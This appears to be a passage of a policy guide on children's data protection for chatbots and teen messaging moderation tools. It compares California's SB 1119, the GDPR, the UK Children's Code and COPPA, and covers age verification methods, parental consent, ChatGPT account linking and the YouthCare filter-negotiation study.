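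When Common Sense Media set up teenage ChatGPT accounts, it found memory, personalised marketing, marketing measurement and personalised ads all on by default. Its assessment says a new California law will require OpenAI to turn these off for Californian teenagers, who should not be able to turn them back on alone, even by unlinking their accounts. The assessment doesn't name the law, but it is very likely SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbot memory is off by default, only a parent can change that setting, and no one can change it if no parent's account is linked.

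SB 1119 matches less closely on advertising. It bans ads that draw on a child's activity across other companies' services and the use of personal information from a child's chats to target ads. It still allows age-appropriate ads based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in products that they express during the session. A separate bill is a less likely candidate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it as replicating parts of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code without the provisions that federal courts found unconstitutional. The original code required default privacy settings, but it covered online services in general.

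Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors and gives no later date for the deletion. Read literally, it removes those rules in January, although their replacements don't start until July, so California will have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027. The protocol on suicide and self-harm stays in force throughout.

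From July, an operator that admits users under 18 must set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some room for exceptions at 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a continuous session
- at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots

Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone.

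The case for parent-only settings is that teenagers who want to keep chatting at midnight will switch off any limit they control. Newsom said of the engineering behind these products that "Parents can't compete" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). But the law gives a 17-year-old no more control over the time limits than a 13-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of evolving capacities. It also serves teenagers in unsafe homes badly, because they can't change any of these settings without linking their account to a parent, who may be the person they need to avoid.

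The final law is more careful about alerts, giving operators a choice when they find a credible and imminent threat. They can notify a linked parent or give the teenager a streamlined way to connect directly to a crisis line. If they notify the parent, they must also tell the teenager, and they may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* also lists notice to a parent among the requirements, but the text does not require it in every case.

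An earlier draft, from June, required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including severe emotional harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). That draft might have required notice of a chatbot conversation about the 15-year-old's bullying. The final law would not, unless the conversation also revealed an imminent danger of suicide or self-harm.

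Teenagers lost some privacy in the same revision. The June draft would have made chatbots delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default, unless a parent agreed to memory. The final law limits how a chatbot uses old conversations but doesn't require the operator to delete them. The operator must keep relevant records for at least three years after notifying a parent of an imminent threat, or after learning that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. In cases of self-harm, the operator must also notify a parent if practicable, and the law doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes.

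SB 1119 also prohibits operators from selling data that a chatbot gathers from a child. A 15-year-old who can authorise a messaging app to sell their data will therefore be unable to authorise a chatbot operator to do the same. Operators may use the data only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default. Training a general model hardly seems necessary to answer one teenager's question, but OpenAI might argue that it helps maintain the service, so regulators or courts may have to decide.

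Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over the safety duties and default settings, but not over the limits on data use. To qualify, a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Independent audits begin by 2029, although companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

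AB 1709, one of the 13 child-safety bills that Newsom signed that day, requires social media platforms either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users out. The bill began as a complete ban on access, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) supported the change to regulating design. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the final definition of addictive features is so broad that the bill still amounts to a ban. If platforms respond by excluding everyone under 16, the 15-year-old will lose any warnings and reporting tools those platforms provide, along with the addictive features.

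### What the GDPR requires in France

The GDPR protects people of every age and treats children as needing particular care. The principles in Article 5 require a company to have a specific purpose for collecting data, collect only what that purpose needs, keep it accurate, delete it when the need ends, protect it, and be able to prove all of this. The accuracy principle matters for classifiers because if the messaging tool wrongly labels the 15-year-old a bully and stores that label, the company is holding inaccurate data about a child.

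Article 6 of the GDPR also requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Of the six it lists, two are realistic for most private moderation tools. The company can ask for *consent*, which must be specific, informed and freely given, or it can rely on *legitimate interests* by showing that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the user's interests don't outweigh that aim. The user's interests carry particular weight if the user is a child. Consent gives the teenager more control, but it may not count as freely given if a parent or school would punish a refusal.

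Flags about self-harm, eating disorders or sexuality also raise a problem under Article 9, which prohibits processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this includes data from which someone can infer such facts. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a private company will usually need explicit consent or a specific national law. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Labelling a message "bullying" may therefore carry lighter duties than labelling it "suicide risk", which gives developers a legal reason to avoid labels they don't need.

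Article 8 of the GDPR covers consent to online services offered directly to children. The default age is 16, but countries can set it as low as 13. Belgium and Sweden chose 13, Austria and Italy 14, and France 15, while Germany and Ireland kept 16. Below that age, a parent has to give or authorise the consent, and in France the child and parent consent together. The rule applies only when a company relies on consent, so it is not a general minimum age for using the internet. The GDPR's introductory text adds that preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. That clearly includes a crisis helpline, but probably not a commercial scanner that also shows helpline numbers.

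Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text says such decisions should not concern children at all. Hiding one insulting message is probably too minor to count. An automatic report to the police or a school is much more likely to count, and an alert to a parent who reacts violently might too. Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer exercises real judgement. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws heavily on it. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so developers should check the current wording.

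Under Article 25, companies must build data protection into the design of their tools and make the protective option the default. The default covers how much data the tool collects, how long the data is kept and who can see it. A company whose messaging tool gives guardians every message by default would have to show that this is necessary, which is difficult because the evidence that full access makes teenagers safer is weak.

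A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages. Outside narrow exceptions, a service may not intercept or store them without the consent of the users concerned, including the friend who replied to the 15-year-old.

The Digital Services Act covers public platforms. Its Article 28 requires those accessible to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bans ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on applying Article 28. They recommend making accounts private by default, turning off features that encourage excessive use, and making it easy to block and mute people. Under the guidelines, parental controls should supplement safe design, not replace it. Platforms should also tell minors when a guardian switches on these controls, because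 guardians can misuse them for surveillance. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply. Very small companies are exempt, and private messaging generally falls outside the Act's definition of a platform, so the guidelines would not cover the 15-year-old's message to a friend.

### The Children's Code and the 2025 changes in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and children there can consent to online services from age 13. In January 2026 the government announced a consultation that included whether to raise that age, so developers should confirm it before launch.

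The UK's Children's Code explains how online services likely to have users under 18 should follow data protection law. The country's data protection regulator began applying it fully in September 2021. The Code covers social media, messaging apps and chatbots, even if their makers intended them for adults, but not services that specifically provide counselling. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts take it into account when they decide whether a company has broken the law.

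The Code's 15 standards start with the best interests of the child and include an impact assessment, privacy information that children can understand, high-privacy defaults, data minimisation and tools for exercising data rights. Companies may not use children's data in ways that are detrimental to the children. Location tracking and profiling should be off by default unless there is a compelling reason to have them on. Using a classifier to infer a teenager's state of mind over several weeks is profiling, so the developer would have to explain why safety requires it to be on by default.

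The Code's standard on parental controls deals most directly with oversight. If a parent can monitor a child's activity or location, the service should give the child an obvious sign while this is happening, so secret monitoring is incompatible with the Code. The Code also distinguishes teenagers aged 13 to 15 from those aged 16 and 17, which fits a schedule that loosens oversight with age better than California's single set of defaults does.

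The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law behind the Code, and most of its data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. It strengthened children's position in one respect, by requiring services likely to have child users to take account of how best to protect and support them, and of how their needs differ by age and stage of development. The Code already included these ideas, but they are now part of the duty to design for data protection.

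The Act also made scanning easier to justify. It created a list of *recognised legitimate interests*, for which a company no longer has to weigh its aim against the user's interests. One of them is safeguarding a vulnerable individual, and the Act counts everyone under 18 as vulnerable. A company must still show that the processing is necessary, and health data still needs an additional legal condition. UK law provides such a condition for safeguarding children, which can apply without consent if asking for it would undermine the protection. A company could rely on these provisions to act on a 15-year-old's message in England, but would need explicit consent to use the same tool in France. Removing the balancing test makes sense for an urgent threat, but is much harder to justify for scanning five million ordinary messages a day, so the necessity requirement has to be the main limit on that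 scanning.

The Act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health information. Companies can now make significant decisions of this kind without human involvement if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human review on request. The right to contest a decision is of limited use to a teenager if the tool has already alerted their parent.

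### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* before a company starts processing likely to put people at high risk. European regulators say two warning signs are usually enough to require one. A moderation tool for teenagers typically has at least four: it monitors systematically, scores people, handles sensitive data and affects children. The UK's Children's Code calls for an assessment from every service it covers.

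For the hypothetical messaging tool with 100,000 teenage users, the assessment would go through these steps:

1. **Describe the processing.** The operator follows a message from capture to deletion and records where the text goes, who can read it and how long each copy lasts. At 50 messages per user, the tool checks five million a day, many of them written to or by people who never installed it.
2. **State the purpose and test whether the processing is necessary.** "Keeping children safe" would justify almost anything. "Recognising bullying and offering the teenager help" is narrow enough to test. The operator then has to ask whether a less intrusive method would do the same job.
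3. **Ask the people affected.** Article 35 calls for their views where appropriate. The operator should ask teenagers separately from their parents, because the two groups may want different things and a teenager may not object to monitoring in front of the parent who wants it.
4. **Identify the risks to people and rate how likely and how severe each one is.** The company's own legal costs don't belong here. The list should include a data breach, a false label, a teenager who stops confiding in friends, and an alert that reaches an abusive parent.
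5. **Choose measures for each risk, then rate it again.** Deleting flagged text after a week reduces what a breach can expose but does nothing about an abusive parent, which needs a different measure, such as letting teenagers choose another adult.
6. **Decide and record the decision.** If the company has a data protection officer, it must seek that person's advice. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before launch, and the regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases.
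7. **Review the assessment when the risk changes.** Adding a classifier for eating disorders or a new alert to schools would be reason enough.

The number of false positives at the second step can change the design. Suppose 500 of the day's five million messages report real bullying and the classifier catches 80% of them, or 400. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, it produces about 5,000 false positives, and only about 7% of flagged messages are real cases. Sending every flag to human reviewers would expose about 5,000 harmless private messages to strangers each day. Showing the flags only to the teenagers would avoid this, and the operator could reserve human review for a smaller group of severe cases.

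California's SB 1119 similarly requires chatbot operators to assess physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children before releasing a new or substantially changed product. They can reuse an assessment made for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. A European assessment would provide much of the material, but the operator would also have to summarise its test results for each harm and cite the benchmarks and research it consulted. It must also publish a child safety policy, whereas the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments. Publishing assessments would be good practice everywhere, because parents and teenagers otherwise have to take the company's conclusions on trust.

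### Where the laws conflict or leave a gap

A developer can meet many of these rules by applying the strictest version everywhere, such as the shortest retention period or the most private default. This fails when one law requires what another restricts. For example, a company that applied SB 1119's three-year retention rule to a teenager in France would need a separate justification under the GDPR, because a Californian duty is not a legal obligation in EU law. The company would do better to handle retention separately in each jurisdiction.

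The laws also differ in how much authority they give parents. Under the GDPR and its UK version, data rights belong to the child, so a parent who asks for a 15-year-old's stored messages is asking on the child's behalf. A company can refuse if the teenager is able to decide and objects, or if disclosure would be against the teenager's interests. COPPA gives the right of access to the parent, and SB 1119 gives the parent control of the settings until the teenager turns 18. A promise that "your parents can never see your messages" would therefore need different wording for a 12-year-old in California and a 15-year-old in England.

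Private messaging has fewer child-specific rules than its risks warrant. SB 1119 covers conversations with chatbots, and the Digital Services Act guidelines cover public platforms. If the 15-year-old in California described the bullying to a companion chatbot, SB 1119 would regulate the chatbot's memory, advertising and response to a crisis, but none of those rules would apply if they sent the same words to a friend through a messaging app that scans for bullying.

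The friend has the weakest position, because a tool on one teenager's phone has no easy way to ask the person at the other end for consent. California's wiretap law generally requires everyone in a private conversation to consent before an outsider intercepts it, and the ePrivacy Directive has a similar rule. The GDPR also protects the friend's data. It exempts a parent who reads messages for purely household purposes, but not the company that runs the software. Developers can reduce the problem by analysing messages on the device and leaving the friend's words out of alerts and stored records, but they will still lack the friend's consent.

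## Establishing age and obtaining consent

Most children's data rules depend on the user's age, but a messaging operator often has only a phone number or email address, which could belong to someone aged 12, 15 or 40. The operator can try to establish each user's age, or it can give everyone the protections meant for teenagers, as SB 1119 allows chatbot operators to do. Protecting everyone suits a tool built for teenagers, because an adult who gets an unneeded warning about bullying loses little. But it doesn't identify children under 13, whose parents must consent, or adults who pose as teenagers to reach minors.

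### What each method reveals and how it fails

| Method | What the user reveals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box, true or not | Anyone can give a false age |
| Prediction from behaviour | When and how they use the service, and what they talk about | Some adults behave like teenagers, and new accounts offer little evidence |
| Face estimation | An image of their face | Estimates can be wrong by several years |
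| Identity document | Name, exact birth date, photo and document number | Many teenagers have no document, and a thief could steal stored copies |
| Device age signal | An age band | Someone enters the wrong age at setup, or several people share the device |
| Cryptographic proof | Only the answer to the age question | It relies on an earlier check, and the user can lend the device |

Self-declaration is good enough for a low-risk choice such as the reading level of a warning. For anything more serious, a false answer has lasting effects. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 when opening an account will be 18 in the company's records at the age of 15, so a bullied 15-year-old could be on adult settings.

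Predicting age from behaviour requires no action from most users. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to Common Sense Media, it considers the age of the account, activity times, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. The drawback is that the company has to analyse adults' behaviour as well, and it may do so repeatedly. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that a prediction can change, so an account that starts with adult settings may later move to the teenage version.

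Estimating age from a face doesn't require a name, and a company can delete the image once it has an estimate. But an error of a few years matters much more at 15 than at 40. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the software would put a person aged fifteen and a half at 18 or older about 16% of the time, and under 13 another 16% of the time. A company could require an estimate of at least 21 before treating anyone as an adult. About 1% of these teenagers would then pass, but about two-thirds of 20-year-olds would need another check.

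Identity documents give an exact birth date and details the age check doesn't need. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) warns that users may have to send these documents to dozens of platforms, and that many adolescents have no suitable document. New York's new chatbot law addresses both problems. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, from 1 January 2027, the law will require providers to use several age-check methods, including one that works without government ID, and to delete all age data after the check.

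Cryptographic proofs can confirm a user's age band without revealing anything else, including their name or birth date. An organisation that already knows the birth date, such as a bank, puts a signed credential on the user's phone. In a simple design, the credential contains scrambled answers to questions such as "at least 13?", "at least 16?" and "at least 18?", each with its own random key. If the messaging tool needs to check whether the user is between 13 and 15, the phone releases only the keys to the first two answers. The tool unscrambles a yes and a no, and checks the bank's signature to confirm that nobody has altered them.

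If the phone showed the same signature to every service, however, those services could compare records and track the user across them. *Zero-knowledge proofs* prevent this by proving that the phone holds a valid signature without revealing it. The proof is still only as reliable as the bank's original check, and teenagers without a bank account or identity papers may be unable to get a credential.

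Regulators have begun to decide which of these methods are acceptable. Eichen and Leong report that California's draft rules for social media accept facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but reject self-declaration. The rules were due to become final by the end of 2026. They will also set the standard for chatbots when a device signal can't establish the user's age, as often happens in a web browser.

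### When a predictor gets age wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are under 18. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 90,000 teenagers and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, a third of the 135,000 people flagged.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the proportion of users who are under 18. If only 2% were under 18, the same predictor would flag 18,000 teenagers and 49,000 adults, so 73% of its flags would be wrong. If 90% were under 18, it would wrongly flag only 5,000 adults but miss 90,000 teenagers. A tool with that high a proportion of teenagers should treat every user as a teenager until there is good evidence otherwise.

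A company can adjust the predictor to flag fewer adults, but it will then miss more teenagers. OpenAI has accepted some mistakes about adults, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company as calling its approach a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff". This is reasonable if a misflagged adult loses only some content for a short time, while a missed 15-year-old might discuss a crisis on adult settings. It is less reasonable for adults who have no ID or don't want to give a company more data. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had placed some adults in the teenage version, and that they were worried about the privacy they would give up to get out.

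In 2026, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for the opposite mistake, treating teenagers as adults. Testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing their parents to drive them places. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version, even though some of its replies stated that the user was 13.

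The system classifies accounts rather than prompts, so this was not a test of 1,000 separate predictions. Common Sense Media doesn't say exactly how many accounts it used. If it used five, and the predictor had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all five would be 1 in 100,000. The result is therefore unlikely if the predictor is highly sensitive to accounts like these. But the accounts resembled one another, so the misses may not have been independent. The system also considers account age and long-term habits, so it may need more than a week to identify a teenager who registered as an adult, and the teenager could have many conversations in that time.

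A parent who sees ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old may also wrongly assume that the teenage protections are on. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to say how quickly those protections should start and to show users whether they are active.

Knowing a user's correct age is useful only if the service acts on it. In the same tests, there was no detectable difference in language, complexity or topics between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. An operator that treats everyone from 13 to 17 alike does not need an exact birth date.

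### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act lets an adult enter the age of a device's main user once, at setup, rather than for each app. When someone downloads and opens an app, the developer must request an age signal, which places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, bars developers from requesting more information than they need, sharing the age signal for purposes the Act doesn't require, or prompting users to change their age. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, but developers who comply in good faith are not liable for a wrong signal.

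The Act does not require anyone to verify the age entered into the phone, so the signal is a form of self-declaration, usually by a parent. It fails if a teenager sets up the phone alone or inherits one from an adult. California's standards would therefore be inconsistent, because a chatbot operator can rely on an unverified age when the user opens an app, but the draft rules would make it reject one from a user who comes through a browser without a signal.

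Developers who hold "clear and convincing" information that a user's age signal is wrong must use that information instead. The Act's examples involve an adult telling the developer the age of a child who uses a family account. It is less clear what should happen if a user with an adult signal tells a chatbot that they are 13. The user might be joking or writing fiction, so one remark seems too little. A week of messages about middle school and needing a lift from a parent would be much stronger evidence. But if chatbot operators have to act on such evidence, they will have a legal reason to examine users' conversations more closely.

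The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considers the Act unconstitutional and says it will block young people from lawful speech and services. The Act requires only the signal, not blocking, but a developer who knows that a user is a child may decide that excluding them is cheaper than complying with children's privacy laws. When the Motion Picture Association asked that developers be allowed to have app stores block minors, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that many developers would use this power to avoid legal duties, which would take the decision away from families. The EFF welcomed the legislature's decision to drop a plan to extend the signal to browsers and websites.

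For the messaging tool, the age signal is the least intrusive starting point, because an age band is enough to choose default settings. But the operator can't use it to change oversight at 15 and 17, because each birthday falls inside a band. The operator could make those changes at 16 and 18 instead, or ask the family for the month and year of birth and keep only the dates on which settings should change.

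### Checking age before a parent has agreed

An operator can break US children's privacy law just by checking a user's age. If it scans a user's face and learns that the user is 11, it has already collected a child's personal data without a parent's consent.

The FTC's *COPPA* policy statement of 25 February 2026 tries to remove this trap. The agency promises not to bring a COPPA case against an operator for collecting, using or disclosing data solely to determine age without prior parental consent. The promise covers software that estimates age, checks that verify it, and systems that infer it from other signals. To benefit, an operator must:

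- use the data for nothing except determining age
- share it only with companies that can protect it and that promise in writing not to reuse it and to delete it promptly
- delete its own copy as soon as it has finished the check
- explain the collection clearly in its privacy policy
- keep the data reasonably secure
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate

The statement covers services for a general audience and services directed to children but not primarily aimed at them. It excludes services aimed primarily at children under 13, which must treat every user as a child. An operator must also comply with COPPA in every other respect. If the check shows that a user is 11, the operator has actual knowledge of the user's age and needs a parent's consent to collect more personal information. Davis Polk, a US law firm, reports that an adviser to the FTC's chair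 called the exception "very narrow".

Under the earlier approach, companies had a reason to ask only for a birth date, which a child could invent, and then apply adult settings. Some parents will dislike that a company can now scan their child's face before asking for parental consent, but the deletion rule makes this more acceptable if companies obey it. The statement is temporary, because the FTC can withdraw it and plans to review the underlying rule. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and they have not promised not to do so in these cases.

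### Proving that a parent has consented

The COPPA rule lists several acceptable ways to obtain verifiable parental consent, and companies can ask the FTC to approve others, but each method has a weakness.

| What the parent does | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan | The operator has no known signature to compare it with |
| Uses a payment card or account that notifies its holder of transactions | The card may belong to another relative, and some parents have none |
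| Speaks to trained staff by phone or video | Staff can judge whether someone seems adult, but not whether they are the parent |
| Provides government ID for a check against a database | The check confirms an identity, not a family relationship |
| Answers questions that a child of 12 or younger should find too hard | Other people in the household may know the answers, and the parent's records may be wrong |
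| Provides photo ID and a face image for comparison | The software can make mistakes, and the operator handles very sensitive data |
| Replies to an email or text and completes a further check | The child may have access to the parent's phone or account |

The amended COPPA rule added a method of obtaining parental consent by text message with a further check, often called *text plus*. After the parent replies, the operator can confirm the consent with another message, or obtain a postal address or phone number and confirm by letter or call. The operator must also tell the parent how to withdraw consent. The method is quick and requires no ID, but it provides weak evidence that a parent consented, because the child may be holding the phone that receives both messages.

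For this reason, the rule allows text plus only if the operator doesn't disclose the child's data. Under the rule, disclosure includes running an email service or chat room where a child can reveal personal data to others. A messaging tool would therefore probably need a stronger consent method for users under 13. A classifier that runs privately and shows its results only to the family might be able to use text plus.

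The listed methods show, with varying reliability, that an adult took part, but none establishes that the adult is the child's parent. To prove the relationship, an operator would need birth certificates or court orders, which would create a dangerous collection of records and exclude many foster families and informal carers. COPPA's lower standard is a sensible compromise for most services, but worrying when consent gives an adult access to a child's messages. An operator could accept a payment card as consent for an account but require stronger evidence before sending anyone alerts.

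Consent also means little if parents don't know what they are agreeing to. Davis Polk notes that companies must now tell parents how they intend to use a child's data, who will receive it and why. For a moderation tool, this disclosure should cover any human reviewers who will read flagged messages.

When a service relies on consent and the child is too young to give it alone, Article 8 of the GDPR requires the service to make reasonable efforts to verify that someone with parental responsibility has agreed, but it doesn't list methods for doing so. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, suggests that an email may be enough for low-risk processing but that riskier processing may call for more proof. Software that reads private messages belongs in the riskier group.

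### The teenager's own agreement

A guardian's consent may permit a company to process a child's data, but it doesn't show that the child knows about the tool or accepts it. Researchers who study minors usually ask for both the parent's consent and the child's *assent*, meaning the agreement of someone who can't legally authorise the study alone. A company that runs a moderation tool should also ask for both, even where the law requires only the guardian's consent.

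The tool should ask for the teenager's consent on their own device, ideally when the guardian isn't watching, and a refusal should change what the tool does. If a 15-year-old refuses, for example, the tool could still show private warnings but send no alerts and store no messages. If the answer changes nothing, the tool is only giving notice, and presenting the question as a choice would mislead the teenager.

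A teenager who is being manipulated may refuse consent because their manipulator told them to. A guardian with good reason to fear this should be able to override the refusal for a limited time, with the teenager's knowledge. A general belief that parents know best is a weaker reason, because it would justify disregarding a 17-year-old's answer as readily as a nine-year-old's.

A 15-year-old in England can consent to an online service processing their data even if a parent objects. The parent may still take away the phone or refuse to pay for the service, but the company shouldn't tell the teenager that the law requires the parent's permission.

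The European Data Protection Board says that once children reach the national age of digital consent, they can confirm, change or withdraw the consent their parents gave. A French teenager whose parents consented to a moderation tool when the child was 13 could therefore withdraw that consent at 15, the age set in France. The operator should ask the teenager on that birthday whether to confirm, change or withdraw it, since few teenagers will know they have this right.

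Consent is the wrong legal ground for anything the tool will do whether or not consent is given. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If an operator intends to keep checking every account for credible threats, it should rely on a ground that permits this, explain which one, and tell teenagers whether they can object. It can reserve consent for real choices, such as whether to send alerts to a guardian or use messages to train a classifier.

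### Counselling without a parent's permission

A teenager who wants advice about violence at home can't safely ask a violent parent for permission. Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, preventive and counselling services offered directly to a child should not need parental consent. Recitals help courts interpret the regulation but aren't binding, whereas the UK has put the exemption into the text of its law.

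The exemption covers only parental consent. A counselling service still needs a legal ground for using the child's data, and a further one if it records health information. If it relies on the child's own consent, the child must be able to understand what they are agreeing to.

The GDPR doesn't define "preventive" or "counselling", so a company could argue that software to detect bullying is preventive. The argument has some merit when the teenager installs the tool and only the teenager sees the results. It is much weaker when a parent buys the app and receives its reports, because the company isn't offering that service directly to the child. A very broad reading would also defeat the purpose of Article 8, since almost any company could describe its monitoring product as preventive.

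An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping help separate from scanning. A 14-year-old in France may need a parent's agreement before the messaging tool can analyse their messages on the basis of consent. They should still be able to open a helpline link before creating an account or passing an age check, and the operator should not record that they did so.

US law is stricter on commercial services that counsel children under 13. An exception in COPPA allows an operator to collect names and contact details to protect a child's safety, but the operator must make reasonable efforts to notify a parent. COPPA does not cover most nonprofit organisations, so a company will usually find it simpler to link to an established nonprofit helpline than to collect the details itself.

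### How ChatGPT links accounts

According to OpenAI, either a guardian or a teenager can ask to link their ChatGPT accounts by sending an invitation to the other's phone number or email address. The accounts are linked only if the other person accepts. A guardian can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can have only one linked guardian. The teenager can see the settings the guardian manages but can't change them while the accounts are linked.

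Either the teenager or the guardian can unlink the accounts, and the guardian is notified if the teenager does so. Once the accounts are unlinked, the guardian can no longer control the settings or receive safety notifications. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older, and OpenAI then informs both people.

Common Sense Media objects that "Parental control is not parental consent." OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but nobody checks this at sign-up. A teenager can use ChatGPT without linking an account to a parent's, and one who has linked an account can unlink it. OpenAI's linking instructions also include no step where the adult proves they are the teenager's parent. A teenager could link to an older friend or to an adult who is manipulating them, who would then control settings and receive notifications meant for a guardian.

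One reason to use a voluntary link between parent and teenager is that COPPA doesn't require parental consent for American teenagers aged 13 or older. Requiring proof of parenthood would mean collecting more documents from millions of families. A voluntary link also shows that the teenager has agreed to it, which the COPPA methods don't, and a teenager may be more willing to accept oversight that they can end. Teenagers with an abusive parent can decline the invitation or link to the safer parent instead. The guardian never receives the conversations, so a mistaken link exposes less than it would in an app that copies every message.

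But some parents will demand that the teenager accept, and a teenager who fears punishment isn't making a free choice. Telling a guardian that the teenager has unlinked their accounts keeps the guardian from relying on notifications that have stopped, but it also tells an abusive guardian that the teenager has tried to get away from their supervision. OpenAI could at least warn the teenager of this before they confirm, and offer a confidential source of help on the same screen.

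Common Sense Media suggests either requiring teenagers to link their account to a parent's or offering some form of notification or help to those without a link. The second option is better, because a compulsory link would shut out teenagers whose parents are absent, dangerous or uninterested. Optional linking is a reasonable way to arrange oversight, but it can't ensure that every user under 18 has permission, as OpenAI's rule requires. The company should either check that permission or stop presenting it as a condition.

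From July 2027, the protective defaults in California's SB 1119 will stay in place even after a teenager unlinks, so teenagers will have less reason to unlink just to escape a setting.

### Setting the filters together

Consent screens usually offer only yes or no, even though a parent and teenager may agree on most of what a tool should do. *YouthCare* (Zhao, Gu et al., 2025) describes a tool that helps parents and teenagers negotiate the details of a video filter through a chatbot in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app.

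Each person can list subjects and score them from −2 for "strongly dislike" to 2 for "strongly like". They can also forward videos they consider suitable or unsuitable, and the software infers the subjects and scores. A 14-year-old might give horror films a 1, for example, while the parent gives them a −2.

The negotiation then has four stages:

1. One person proposes a set of preferences, and the chatbot shows it to the other, who can accept or change it.
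2. If they disagree, the chatbot asks each person to explain their choices.
3. It passes each person's reasons to the other and asks whether either wants to compromise. It can repeat this stage several times.
4. It compares the revised preferences and, if they match, saves them as the family's shared settings.

YouthCare then checks videos against both these settings and general age-rating standards. Parents can also see summaries of the kinds of video their child has watched, but not a list of individual videos.

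Zhao and colleagues tested it with 10 parent-child pairs for 30 to 60 minutes. Eight pairs reached agreement, and the other two did not finish within the 10 minutes allowed. On a five-point scale, parents gave the joint negotiation an average rating of 4.63, and children gave it 4.4. Some children preferred explaining themselves to a chatbot over arguing with a parent face to face. In earlier interviews, one child had said that family discussions usually ended with the parents getting their way.

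The trial is encouraging but provides little evidence about older teenagers. The children were aged 8 to 15, and only four were 13 or older. The researchers also recruited families who already knew about the risks of online video and wanted to act on them. An 80% agreement rate doesn't show who gave way, and a child may accept a parent's preference because further argument seems pointless. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their design incorrectly assumes parents and children negotiate as equals.

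In YouthCare, if the rounds run out without an agreement, the existing settings stand, which may favour whoever made the first proposal. A moderation tool for teenagers could instead default to the more private setting for subjects such as friendship and romance, and to the more protective one for threats and sexual approaches by adults. Both people would know this before they began, so neither could win on every subject by refusing to compromise.

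The 15-year-old and a parent could use such a process to decide which kinds of bullying, if any, should trigger an alert. They might choose alerts for threats of violence but let the teenager decide whether to mention insults between classmates. The teenager should know before typing anything that the chatbot will share their reasons with the parent, since an honest explanation of why they want insults kept private could reveal the bullying.

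## Collecting less data and choosing where the analysis runs

A family can agree on every setting of a moderation tool and still know little about what its operator stores. The messaging tool with 100,000 teenage users could check the 15-year-old's messages about bullying without keeping them, or build a record of the teenager's friendships, moods and movements, depending on which data the operator collects and which machine runs the classifier.

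### A procedure for collecting less

An operator can put data minimisation into practice in five steps:

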